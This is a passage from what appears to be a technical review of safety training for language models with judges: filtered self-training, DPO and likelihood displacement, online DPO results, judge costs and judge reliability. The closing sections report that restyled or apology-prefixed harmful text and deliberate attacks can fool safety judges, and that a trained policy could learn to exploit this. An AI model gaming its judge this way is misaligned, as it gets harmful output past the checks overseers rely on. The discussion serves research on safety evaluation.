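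Results were best when right answers carried only about 10 to 20 per cent of the total weight, and accuracy dropped markedly above 50 per cent. In another test, run over several rounds on GSM8K, the researchers sampled 64 solutions per problem, kept only the first right one and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. The model then solved 79.6 per cent of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 75.4 per cent with randomly drawn training samples. This selection helped less in the early rounds on the harder MATH problems, where right answers were scarce.

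The evidence on wrong answers is less clear in a broader comparison. In *Self-Distillation Zero*, He, Kaur and colleagues (2026) trained two models with several methods at equal compute and averaged their accuracy over eight mathematics and programming tests.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.8 | 41.1 |
| SFT on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model | 50.0 | 42.4 |
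| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 53.1 | 44.8 |
| Fine-tuning on self-corrections | 57.6 | 50.3 |

GRPO learns from wrong answers as well as right ones, but it performed slightly worse overall than rejection-sampling fine-tuning, though it was ahead on some tests, including MATH. This does not contradict the GSM8K result, because the two methods differ in more than their use of wrong answers. It does show that a method that learns from wrong answers can still do no better overall than one that discards them.

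The last row of the table shows a way to use failures without lowering the probability of anything. The model writes an attempt, is told whether it was right, and writes a second version. If the second version is correct, the researchers keep the example and apply the next-token loss both to the correction and to the whole sequence, including the failed attempt. Training on 6,000 such examples worked better than training on filtered solutions to 15,000 questions. For web text, the equivalent would be a rollout that begins to threaten the neighbour and then changes course.

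Both models also gained more from their own filtered solutions than from a stronger model's. In the Meta result, by contrast, SFT on rewrites did as well as judge-filtered likelihood training. The instruction-tuned models could already solve about half of the test problems, so they produced plenty of good solutions to select, whereas a small base model produces far fewer good samples.

### How reliable the filter has to be

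*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors in the filter affect the trained model. The study used programs because tests can establish whether a program is correct, which let the researchers add known amounts of error to the filter.

In the first experiment, a model with 14 billion parameters wrote complete computer games from short descriptions. A strict filter kept only games that started without any error. After three rounds of sampling, filtering and retraining, the share of games that started without error rose from 8.8 to 42.2 per cent on types of game that the model had not trained on. A lenient filter, which only checked that the game engine could open the project, accepted 887 of 888 candidates, only 73 of which passed the strict filter. After one round of training on equal numbers of games, the share was 8.6 per cent with the lenient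 filter and 13.6 per cent with the strict one.

Fresh samples also helped in this experiment. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the first round's accepted games with the same number from a later, better model, the result rose from 13.6 to 22.4 per cent, although all games in both sets had passed the same filter.

The second experiment used short programming problems and a 4-billion-parameter model that solved 20.4 per cent of 470 test problems. Each training set contained 1,300 of the model's own programs and a fixed set of human solutions. Only the filter's precision, the share of accepted programs that were correct, varied. The figures are averages over 23 training runs.

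| Accepted programs that were correct | Gain on test problems (percentage points) | Gain if proportional to precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.69 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to the filter's precision. Having fewer correct programs does not explain the smaller gain from a less precise filter. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues found that replacing a quarter of the correct programs with duplicates of the remaining ones caused no measurable loss, while replacing them with wrong programs lowered the result by 2.57 points.

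Rejecting good samples made little difference. When the filter wrongly discarded three quarters of the correct programs for every problem, and the researchers filled the set from the rest, the result changed by −0.03 points (95 per cent interval −0.74 to +0.63). When wrong programs made up a quarter of the set, the result fell by 1.58 points.

GRPO is affected differently, because it gives the policy a low reward for a good sample that the judge wrongly rejects. At equal error rates, the policy's own training samples were correct less often when the filter wrongly rejected a quarter of the correct programs than when it made no errors (0.608 against 0.696 on the study's scale). Performance on test problems also appeared lower, but the uncertainty was too large to be sure. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning doesn't use the information in bad samples, but it can tolerate a judge that is too harsh.

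Drawing more samples did not compensate for a poor filter. Going from 8 to 32 candidates per problem added 1.62 points with the strict filter. With a filter that accepted programs passing at least half, but not all, of the tests, it added 0.31 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Filtering can help even when the model judges its own samples. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, had Qwen3-4B check its own solutions in three stages, with up to five verdicts per stage, and accept only those that passed every time. On programming problems, training on the accepted solutions improved the model, while training on unfiltered samples made it worse. The Apple study of self-distillation had found gains without a filter, but they depended on a higher sampling temperature and on truncation.

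Requiring fifteen favourable verdicts in a row increases precision but rejects more good samples. If the verdicts were independent, a good solution that passes each check 95 per cent of the time would pass all fifteen about 46 per cent of the time, and a bad one that passes each check 70 per cent of the time would pass all fifteen about once in 200 cases. A model tends to repeat its mistakes when it judges the same sample again, so the real gain in precision is smaller. Lee and Liang found that strict checking can leave too little training data when the model writes only a few candidates per question.

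If these findings carry over to safety, a developer using judge-filtered likelihood should make the judge strict and skip any prefix for which no candidate clearly passes. Tan and colleagues always train on the highest-scoring candidate, however low its score, and do not report a version with a threshold. But strictness may do more harm in safety than in programming. Zhou and colleagues kept the number of accepted programs for each problem constant, so their harsh filter never removed a subject from the training data. A safety judge that penalizes every mention of a minority group would reject even decent candidates, leaving none for some prefixes, and the policy would not be trained to continue those texts well.

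## Preference training on pairs of continuations

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on both the chosen and the rejected text in each comparison, whereas judge-filtered likelihood discards the rejected text. In the barking dog example, the chosen text might be "call the council in the morning" and the rejected text "throw a brick through his window".

### The loss and its gradient

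DPO measures the policy $\pi_\theta$ against a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training. For a prefix $x$, a chosen text $y_c$ and a rejected text $y_r$, the margin is

$$m = \beta \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]$$

and the loss is

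$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

Each logarithm inside the brackets measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of one text, in nats, where one nat is a factor of about 2.7. Before training, both logarithms are zero, so the margin is zero and the loss is 0.693. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the council text by 2 nats, making it 7.4 times as likely, and lowers that of the brick text by 3 nats, making it a twentieth as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 and the loss is about 0.474.

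The formula comes from reinforcement learning. Suppose every text has a reward $r(x,y)$, and a developer wants a policy with a high average reward but subtracts a penalty, $\beta$ times the policy's divergence from the reference model. The best policy for this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both texts in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, which leaves exactly the margin. If the probability that a judge prefers $y_c$ is $\sigma$ of the difference in rewards, the DPO loss is the ordinary likelihood loss for predicting the judge's choices. Developers therefore don't need to train a separate model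 of the reward.

The gradient shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\right]$$

Preference training raises the log-probability of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected text with equal weight. This weight includes a factor $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. The factor is 0.5 at the start, falls to 0.38 at a margin of 0.5 and is close to zero once the margin is large. SFT has no such factor, so it keeps raising the log-probability of its target however often the policy has already learned from it.

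The value of $\beta$ determines how far the policy can move from the reference model before the gradient from a pair becomes small. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same changes of +2 and −3 nats would give a margin of 2.5 and a weight of 0.08, so the pair would have little further effect on training. Five nats is a small change for a long text, about 0.04 nats per token over a continuation of 128 tokens.

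### When the chosen text becomes less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability. If training lowers the log-probability of the council continuation by 2 nats and that of the brick continuation by 7, the margin is 0.1 × (−2 + 7) = 0.5, and the loss is again 0.474. The council continuation is then about a seventh as likely as before, and the brick continuation about a thousandth as likely. The lost probability has to go to other continuations, which could include "ring the landlord" or "poison the dog".

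Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the texts that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if those texts are much worse. Earlier researchers had blamed it on small models, long answers or large datasets, but Razin and colleagues produced it with a single prompt and one-token answers. They trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" as a reply to a statement. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose.

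Their explanation rests on how a language model scores a token, which is by taking the inner product of a vector for the context and a vector for the token. With the token vectors held fixed, DPO moves the context vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. An invented example with two dimensions shows what can go wrong. Let "No" be (−2, 1), "Never" (−3, 0) and "Yes" (2, 1), where the first number stands for how affirmative a word is. "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1), and a step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −3 and of "Yes" by +3. The step widens the gap between "No" and "Never", as the loss requires, but it also raises the score of "Yes", because "No" is less negative than "Never" and the difference between them therefore points towards agreement.

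For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how similar the two texts look to the model, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_c, y_r) = \left\langle \sum_{k} h_k^{c},\, \sum_{k'} h_{k'}^{r} \right\rangle - \left\| \sum_{k} h_k^{c} \right\|^2$$

Here $h_k^{c}$ and $h_{k'}^{r}$ are the model's context vectors at each position in the chosen and the rejected text. A high score means the model represents the two texts similarly. When Razin and colleagues trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, the probability of the chosen texts always fell more in groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one text into the other did not predict the fall.

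They then used DPO to train two chat models to refuse harmful requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a refusal counted as better than an answer that complied. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70 per cent of the pairs both answers were refusals, and a separate reward model chose between them. After training, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. The falls on unseen requests were similar.

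Adding an SFT term for the chosen answer to the loss prevented the drop. Training only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals more than adding the SFT term did. Pairs in which one answer refused and the other complied tended to have low scores, so the filter mostly kept pairs with the difference the developers cared about.

### Fresh pairs and the choice of DPO

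Razin and colleagues built all their pairs before training began. If a model starts to comply with harmful requests halfway through such a run, no pair contains its new answers, and nothing in the data lowers their probability. Online DPO might correct this, because the current policy writes the new samples and the judge can reject the bad ones. This is an inference from how the method works, but *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for it. When they trained with online DPO on mathematics, the probability of the chosen texts did not fall substantially, and adding an SFT term brought no benefit.

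The main experiment varied how often the model that writes the samples receives the policy's latest weights. It never receives them in offline DPO, receives them every few updates in semi-online DPO, and receives them after every update in online DPO. All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One set of runs used math problems with checkable answers, and the other used users' requests to a chatbot, with a reward model scoring the responses.

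| Training | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, also online | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The first column shows results for the models trained on mathematics. The other two measure the quality of chat answers from the models trained on users' requests. Fresh samples made a large difference, especially for chat, while DPO and GRPO performed about equally well. On mathematics, refreshing the sampling weights only every 100 updates matched fully online training, with an accuracy of 58.9 per cent. The same interval was unstable for chat, where 100 updates would have covered the small set of prompts about three times.

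Tan and colleagues cite this comparison as one reason for using DPO. Their other reason is that DPO can use texts that the policy didn't generate, because its loss depends only on how likely two texts are under the policy and the reference model. GRPO's calculation assumes that the current policy, or a very recent version of it, generated the samples, which isn't true of an original continuation or a rewrite. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that GRPO has no proof that justifies using older or outside samples.

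This advantage mattered little in continued training, since DPO on sixteen rollouts alone did nearly as well as DPO with an original continuation added. It should matter far more when training from scratch, where only outside texts are usable at first, but none of the reported online DPO runs did this.

DPO uses only two of the candidates, however many the judge has scored. Discarding the rest may lose little, because when Lanchantin and colleagues paired every correct answer to a mathematics problem with every incorrect one, the results hardly changed. They also found that DPO runs sometimes diverged suddenly, and that in mathematics the policy's choice of next token became much less varied under both DPO and GRPO. A developer would have to watch for both problems.

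### Rewrites against rollouts, without a judge

The table below shows the results of online DPO in the Meta safety experiment. All runs use continued training on the unsafe RedPajama text. For comparison, the base model has a safety score of 76.9, and SFT on rewrites scores 86.5, with quality close to 50 on both kinds of prefix.

| Candidates for each prefix | Quality, ordinary prefixes | Quality, unsafe prefixes | Standard evaluations | Safety score |
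|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No judge* | | | | |
| Rewrite always chosen, rollout always rejected | 53.6 | 83.1 | 48.8 | 77.7 |
| *Judge ranks the candidates* | | | | |
| Rewrite, 1 rollout | 60.2 | 87.2 | 48.5 | 81.9 |
| Original, 1 rollout | 55.7 | 84.7 | 48.4 | 82.5 |
| Original, 2 rollouts | 57.3 | 85.0 | 47.4 | 86.2 |
| Original, 4 rollouts | 63.0 | 69.9 | 48.3 | 85.2 |
| Original, 8 rollouts | 69.0 | 73.8 | 48.3 | 85.4 |
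| Original, 16 rollouts | 73.6 | 77.7 | 49.1 | 91.1 |
| 16 rollouts only | 71.1 | 72.0 | 49.7 | 88.9 |
| Original, rewrite, 1 rollout | 58.1 | 52.3 | 48.6 | 88.9 |
| Original, rewrite, 2 rollouts | 57.8 | 89.4 | 48.6 | 86.6 |
| Original, rewrite, 4 rollouts | 62.3 | 68.6 | 48.9 | 88.4 |
| Original, rewrite, 16 rollouts | 72.5 | 75.4 | 49.1 | 88.9 |
| 16 rollouts, each compared only with the original | 59.6 | 51.9 | 48.8 | 89.0 |

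The variant without a judge adapts an idea from SPIN, the method in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024). SPIN starts from prompts with answers written by people. The model also answers each prompt, and training treats the human answer as chosen and the model's answer as rejected. The loss is the same as in DPO, according to *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes a toolkit for aligning models. The reference model writes the rejected answers. It stays frozen for one pass through the data, then takes on the trained policy's weights for the next pass.

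SPIN makes preference pairs from data without preference labels by treating the human answer as better than the model's. After one round, it performed about as well as DPO trained on 62,000 new preference pairs, and after the second it did better on most of the test datasets. The labels are reliable as long as people write better answers than the model does. Tan and colleagues replaced the human answer with the rewrite and sampled a new rollout from the current policy at every step.

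Preference training raised the win rate on unsafe prefixes to 83.1, but the safety score was 77.7, less than a point above the base model's. SFT on the same rewrites raised the safety score by nearly ten points.

A likely reason, though Tan and colleagues did not test it, is that a rewrite and a rollout differ in many ways besides safety. A person wrote most of the words in a rewrite, while a model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote the rollout, which may ramble, repeat itself or become incoherent. Often the two do not differ in safety at all. When Tan and colleagues sampled from the base model on the unsafe RedPajama test prefixes, the evaluation judge rated 70.2 per cent of the continuations safe. If nearly all the rewrites are safe, roughly seven pairs in ten would consist of two safe texts, much like the pairs of refusals in the experiment by Razin and colleagues. In those pairs, the rollout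 would still be the rejected text even though it is safe.

The gradient suggests how this could undo the benefit of good targets. At the first update, the judge-free pair and SFT on rewrites push the policy in the same direction on average. The push away from unfiltered rollouts averages zero, for the same reason that training on them does, which leaves only the push towards the rewrite. The two methods' updates start to differ as the margin grows. If the policy learns to favour the rewrite's style over its own by only a quarter of a nat per token, the gap over 128 tokens is 32 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is then 3.2 and the pair's weight is only 0.04. Training on that pair would have nearly stopped, whether or not the policy had learned anything about safety. Under SFT, every harmless word in the rewrite would still be a target with full weight.

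### Letting a judge rank the pair

When a judge scores the candidates, as in judge-filtered likelihood, either the rewrite or the rollout can be the chosen text. For example, the judge can prefer a safe, fluent rollout to a clumsy rewrite.

The runs with one rewrite and one rollout isolate the judge's contribution, because they use the same candidates and loss and differ only in the labels. Ranking by the judge raised the safety score from 77.7 to 81.9, the win rate on ordinary prefixes from 53.6 to 60.2, and the win rate on unsafe prefixes from 83.1 to 87.2. All three improved, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

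Replacing the rewrite with the original continuation gave a safety score of 82.5, which differs from the score with the rewrite by only 0.6 points, too little to interpret. The rewrite should be the better candidate because it is usually safer. But an unsafe original may also be useful, because if the rollout is safe, the judge can reject the original, and the pair then contrasts a decent continuation with an abusive one.

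Judge-filtered likelihood training gained almost no quality on unsafe prefixes when the candidates were a rewrite and one rollout. Comparing it with DPO is therefore close to a direct test of the losing text's contribution, which is large for quality on these prefixes.

### From one rollout to sixteen

More rollouts give the judge more to choose from. If 20 per cent of the policy's continuations of a prefix are safe, the chance that at least one of $n$ samples is safe is $1 - 0.8^n$, which is 20 per cent for one sample, 36 per cent for two, 59 per cent for four, 83 per cent for eight and 97 per cent for sixteen. With a single rollout, the policy would rarely have a safe text of its own to learn from.

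Few prefixes are that difficult, given that about 70 per cent of the base model's sampled continuations were safe even on the unsafe test set. For typical prefixes, extra rollouts help more by making it likelier that the sample still includes both safe and unsafe texts as the policy improves. If 93 per cent of continuations are safe, two rollouts include both kinds about 13 per cent of the time, and sixteen do so about 69 per cent of the time. The real figures are probably lower, because unsafe continuations cluster on certain prefixes, but a larger sample still helps.

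Safety improves unevenly as rollouts are added. With the original continuation plus 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 rollouts, the safety scores are 82.5, 86.2, 85.2, 85.4 and 91.1. The score does not improve between two rollouts and eight, then rises by almost six points at sixteen. Tan and colleagues say that safety generally improves with more rollouts, and they expect further gains beyond sixteen. The trend is much clearer for quality on ordinary prefixes, which rises at every step, from 55.7 to 73.6.

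Another set of results in the same paper makes the late jump doubtful. In these results, Tan and colleagues' method has a safety score of 92.3 with eight rollouts and 92.7 with sixteen. The recipe may have been somewhat different, but the paper's two scores for eight rollouts differ by nearly seven points, which is more than most of the differences between methods in the table above. Either some detail of the recipe matters as much as the number of rollouts, or repeated runs vary a good deal.

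Rewrites may also substitute for extra rollouts for safety. When the candidates included both the original and the rewrite, the safety score was 88.9 with either one rollout or sixteen, and the extra fifteen mainly improved the writing. Sixteen rollouts alone also reached 88.9, so a developer who can use that many seems not to need a rewriter. However, judging that many samples for every prefix is the most resource-intensive part of the recipe.

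Quality on unsafe prefixes is the most erratic measure. Adding the original to the run with one rewrite and one rollout cut the win rate from 87.2 to 52.3, and adding a second rollout raised it to 89.4. There is no obvious reason for the method itself to cause such swings. However, no run has both a win rate above 80 on unsafe prefixes and a safety score above 87. The quality judge scores continuations on how well they fit the page, regardless of whether they are harmful, so staying on the subject of an abusive page may win comparisons but lower the safety score. The runs with the highest win rates on unsafe prefixes are therefore not necessarily the best. The run with the original and sixteen rollouts has a lower win rate there, 77.7, but the highest safety score and the highest quality on ordinary prefixes.

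That model also shows no sign of the collapse that followed SFT on one rollout. In a separate comparison of repetition on ordinary prefixes, the evaluation judge preferred that model's text over the base model's in 73.9 per cent of cases.

### Where the safety gain comes from

The average is 91.1, but the scores differ greatly between the five test sets. The table gives the percentage of continuations that the evaluation judge rated safe.

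| Test set | Base model | Plain next-token training | Online DPO, original and 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 88.1 | 87.1 | 96.0 |
| Unsafe RedPajama prefixes | 68.0 | 67.4 | 93.4 |
| ToxiGen | 80.1 | 82.0 | 93.1 |
| XSTest, harmless questions | 85.2 | 87.6 | 88.4 |
| XSTest, harmful questions | 39.5 | 35.0 | 49.0 |

The largest gain, 25 points, is on text from the same filtered source as the training data. With weights that reproduce the published averages, this gain accounts for slightly more than half of the total improvement. The gains on RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen show that some of what the policy learned carries over to other offensive text.

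It carries over much less to requests for help with something harmful. After training, about half of the answers to XSTest's harmful questions were still unsafe. The set has only 200 such questions, so the gain from 39.5 to 49.0 is less than two standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. These questions also make up only about 6 per cent of the average, so a model could fail nearly all of them and still score well overall. This weakness is unsurprising, because the model learned from web pages selected for curse words, and a polite question about how to hurt someone looks nothing like the training prefixes.

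Tan and colleagues later combined DPO with SFT in a single loss. After each continuation, the policy writes a short judgment of whether its own text is safe, which it learns to do by imitating the training judge's written judgments. With sixteen rollouts, 69.5 per cent of answers to the harmful questions were safe, compared with 52.5 per cent for the matching model without self-judgments. With four rollouts, self-judgments made no difference to these answers (54.0 per cent were safe with them and 54.5 without), so the gain with sixteen rollouts needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

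### Effects on factuality

The model with the best safety score had a factuality score of 38.0, down from 42.3 for the base model. Part of the drop comes from the training text, since plain next-token training on the same documents gave 40.8. The remaining 2.8 points presumably come from preference training. The safety judge does not check facts, and the quality judge is told to consider them only when both continuations are coherent, so a policy can improve its reward by making up fluent, harmless claims.

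The factuality score is a questionable measure. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scores 26.3 and the small model scores 42.3, even though the Llama model does much better on standard knowledge tests. A four-point drop in this score is a reason to check for errors, but it does not show how many more false statements a reader would encounter.

Tan and colleagues conclude that training for safety does not bring factuality, that training for factuality does not bring safety, and that a developer who wants both must reward both. Their results support the first claim better than the second. A model trained for factuality on the cleaner SlimPajama text, with no safety verdict in its reward, reached a safety score of 85.1, and one trained only for quality reached 84.9. Both scores are about eight points above the base model's, while plain training on SlimPajama had not changed the score. GPT-OSS-120B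 judged these two models in both training and evaluation, so the comparison with the safety runs is not clean. Still, some of the safety gain under online DPO may come from preferring better writing in general, without any judgment about harm.

Lanchantin and colleagues found a similar side effect when they ran online DPO on chat requests alone, which cut accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent. When they trained on chat and mathematics together, each with its own reward, accuracy rose to 57.3 per cent, close to that of the model trained only on mathematics. The Arena-Hard score was 57.1, higher than with chat training alone. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest adding up the rewards for safety, factuality and quality, but do not report a run that uses all three.

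## What the judge has to do and what it costs

The methods differ in whether they need a judge, when they need it, and what it has to decide.

| Method | Rewriter | Judge before training | Judge during training | Decision needed during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain next-token training | No | No | No | – |
| Control tokens | No | Labels every sentence | No | – |
| SFT on one rollout | No | No | No | – |
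| SFT on rewrites | Yes | Helps to train the rewriter | No | – |
| Online DPO, rewrite always chosen | Yes | Helps to train the rewriter | No | – |
| Judge-filtered likelihood, as in the Meta study | Yes | Helps to train the rewriter | Yes | The best candidate |
| Online DPO, judge ranks the candidates | Optional | Only if there is a rewriter | Yes | The best and the worst candidate |

A developer with a good ready-made rewriter could skip the judge before training. During training, identifying the worst candidate requires no extra scoring, because the judge already has to score every candidate to find the best one.

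### Building the training judge

Tan and colleagues trained the training judge from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same model as the rewriter, to judge both safety and quality. They kept a safety label for training only if eight separate judgments of the text agreed. This removes many wrong labels, but it also removes borderline texts, and the judge will later have to score such texts among the policy's rollouts.

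For the quality task, they needed pairs of continuations in which the better one was known. They gave a language model a prefix and its original continuation, and had it write a version that closely resembled the original but contained factual errors or unsafe content. The judge sees the prefix and both continuations and has to pick the original. They trained the judge with GRPO, rewarding correct verdicts, and its accuracy on held-out examples rose from near chance to above 90 per cent on both tasks.

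Without this training, the 8-billion-parameter model judged quality about as well as guessing. It picked the right continuation in 45 to 56 per cent of cases, depending on the source of the text, when guessing would give 50. A version of the same model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, reached 53 to 64 per cent. Two models with 70 billion parameters reached 64 to 86 per cent, but Tan and colleagues considered even these too weak to use without fine-tuning. The models mainly erred by choosing continuations that felt complete over those that fitted the context.

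How the pairs were made may have encouraged this fault. The original continuations stop after 128 tokens, often mid-sentence, while a model writing a spoiled version may finish its last sentence. If so, the trained judge could owe some of its accuracy to preferring text that breaks off, or to recognising machine-written prose. Neither skill helps it rank sixteen rollouts from the same policy. Testing the judge on pairs of rollouts that people had ranked would show how much of its 90 per cent accuracy carries over to rollouts.

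### One text at a time, or two

With $K$ candidates, five safety judgments of each text and five quality comparisons of each pair, the number of calls per prefix is

$$5K + 5\,\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

The number of safety calls grows in proportion to the number of candidates, while the number of quality calls grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates. The table applies the formula to online DPO with the original continuation included as a candidate. The last column multiplies the calls per prefix by 512,000, the number of prefixes in a 2,000-step run.

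| Rollouts | Candidates | Safety calls per prefix | Quality calls per prefix | Calls in the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 7.7 million |
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 15 | 15.4 million |
| 4 | 5 | 25 | 50 | 38.4 million |
| 8 | 9 | 45 | 180 | 115 million |
| 16 | 17 | 85 | 680 | 392 million |

Going from eight rollouts to sixteen doubles the text the policy generates but multiplies the judge's calls by 3.4. If a verdict with its written reasoning took 100 tokens on average, the judge would generate about 39 billion tokens in the largest run, compared with about one billion for the policy's rollouts. Because the judge has nearly six times as many parameters, generating its verdicts alone would take roughly 200 times as much compute as generating the rollouts. The 100 tokens are a guess, but the judge would still use most of the compute at ten tokens per verdict.

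Safety and quality each add between 0 and 1 to a candidate's total. If the five safety verdicts on each text are unanimous, a safe text scores at least 1 and an unsafe one at most 1, so an unsafe continuation can at best tie with a safe one, however well it reads. It can become the chosen text only if every candidate is unsafe, or if some safety verdicts are split or wrong.

### Cheaper comparisons and smaller judges

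Comparing every rollout with a single fixed candidate, which Tan and colleagues call a pivot, saves judge calls. Using the original continuation as the pivot for sixteen rollouts cuts quality calls from 680 to 80 per prefix.

| Goal of training | Comparisons | Quality, ordinary prefixes | Safety or factuality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, 16 rollouts | All pairs | 73.6 | 91.1 |
| Safety, 16 rollouts | With the original only | 59.6 | 89.0 |
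| Factuality, 8 rollouts | All pairs | 83.1 | 56.9 |
| Factuality, 8 rollouts | With the original only | 64.2 | 55.7 |
| Quality, 8 rollouts | All pairs | 84.3 | – |
| Quality, 8 rollouts | With the original only | 72.1 | – |

The shortcut lowers quality by 12 to 19 points but safety or factuality by only one or two. In safety training, it also lowers the win rate on unsafe prefixes from 77.7 to 51.9, close to the base model's level.

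The loss of quality is probably due to ties. Comparing each rollout with one opponent five times allows only six different scores. If a person's text beats all sixteen rollouts every time, the rollouts all score zero for quality, and the judge's verdicts don't show which one is better written. Safety suffers less because the judge still scores it separately for each text.

Tan and colleagues leave open how to make fewer judge calls without losing quality. A knockout tournament might work, because DPO needs only the best and worst texts. If the verdicts are consistent, a tournament can find both among 17 texts with 24 comparisons, instead of the 136 needed to compare every pair. Real verdicts are noisy, however, so one wrong verdict could eliminate a good text.

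A smaller judge also saves compute. In quality training with eight rollouts, the policy reached a win rate of 72.1 with the tuned 8-billion-parameter judge and 84.3 with GPT-OSS-120B, which was only prompted, not tuned. Tan and colleagues describe the small judge as not far behind. The 12-point gap may overstate its weakness, since GPT-OSS-120B also did the evaluation and would naturally rate a policy trained on its own preferences higher.

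For safety, the small tuned judge may be good enough. In runs with four rollouts that also trained the policy to judge itself, 53.5 per cent of the answers to XSTest's harmful questions were safe with the small judge and 45.5 per cent with GPT-OSS-120B. With only 200 questions, that difference could be chance. A comparison over all five test sets is hard to use, because four of the five figures for GPT-OSS-120B in one table appear in another as the small judge's results. The small judge has a clearer practical advantage, since it fitted on the same eight-GPU machine as the policy, while GPT-OSS-120B needed separate machines and slowed training.

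### How often safety judges are wrong

Estimates of the reliability of safety judges range from near-human to near-random, mainly because researchers test them on different texts.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the most pessimistic estimate of judges' accuracy. The study tested four chat models on 100 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, both directly and with four methods of attack. People then rated 6,642 of the answers from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful. StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, had flagged all of these answers as harmful, but people agreed on only 1,437 of them, or 22 per cent. Four other judges, including LlamaGuard-3 and HarmBench's own classifier, did only slightly better on average than a coin flip.

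These judges would do better on an ordinary mixture of answers, because the audit left out the many plain refusals that any judge recognises. People labelled only the answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, so the audit also provides little evidence about harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed.

*Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a safety test for models that process sound and video, reports much more favourable results. Five large language models voted on whether each answer was harmful. Their majority vote matched the consensus of three human annotators on 92.2 per cent of a representative sample of 500 answers. Of the 39 disagreements, 24 concerned borderline severity, 10 depended on cultural context, and the other five were clear errors by the models.

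Policy training probably begins in conditions like those of *Omni-SafetyBench*, with ordinary text that nobody wrote to deceive a judge. As thousands of updates reward whatever the judge passes, the conditions may become more like those of the other study.

A judge's reliability also depends on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that language models were better at recognising overt harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Judges also disagreed widely about the same output. The Meta training texts, chosen for their curse words, are towards the easier end of this range. A developer who used the same recipe against dangerous medical or financial advice should expect a worse judge and therefore a worse policy.

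Style can mislead a judge even when the content stays the same. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) showed that changing the style of harmful outputs could raise the share that a judge passed as safe by up to 24 percentage points. Deliberate attacks made some judges pass every harmful text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a finding by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) that an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98 per cent. A policy trained on such a judge could learn to open harmful text with an apology.

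Text without substance causes errors in both directions. The Meta safety judge, which is not given the prefix, rates meaningless strings as safe. According to *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), prompt-based judges score above 0.9 on the benchmark's scale at recognising refusals and redirections, but they overrate the harm of an answer that promises a step-by-step guide and then stops. These judges assess answers to harmful requests, so they may treat the promise as compliance even though it contains nothing dangerous.

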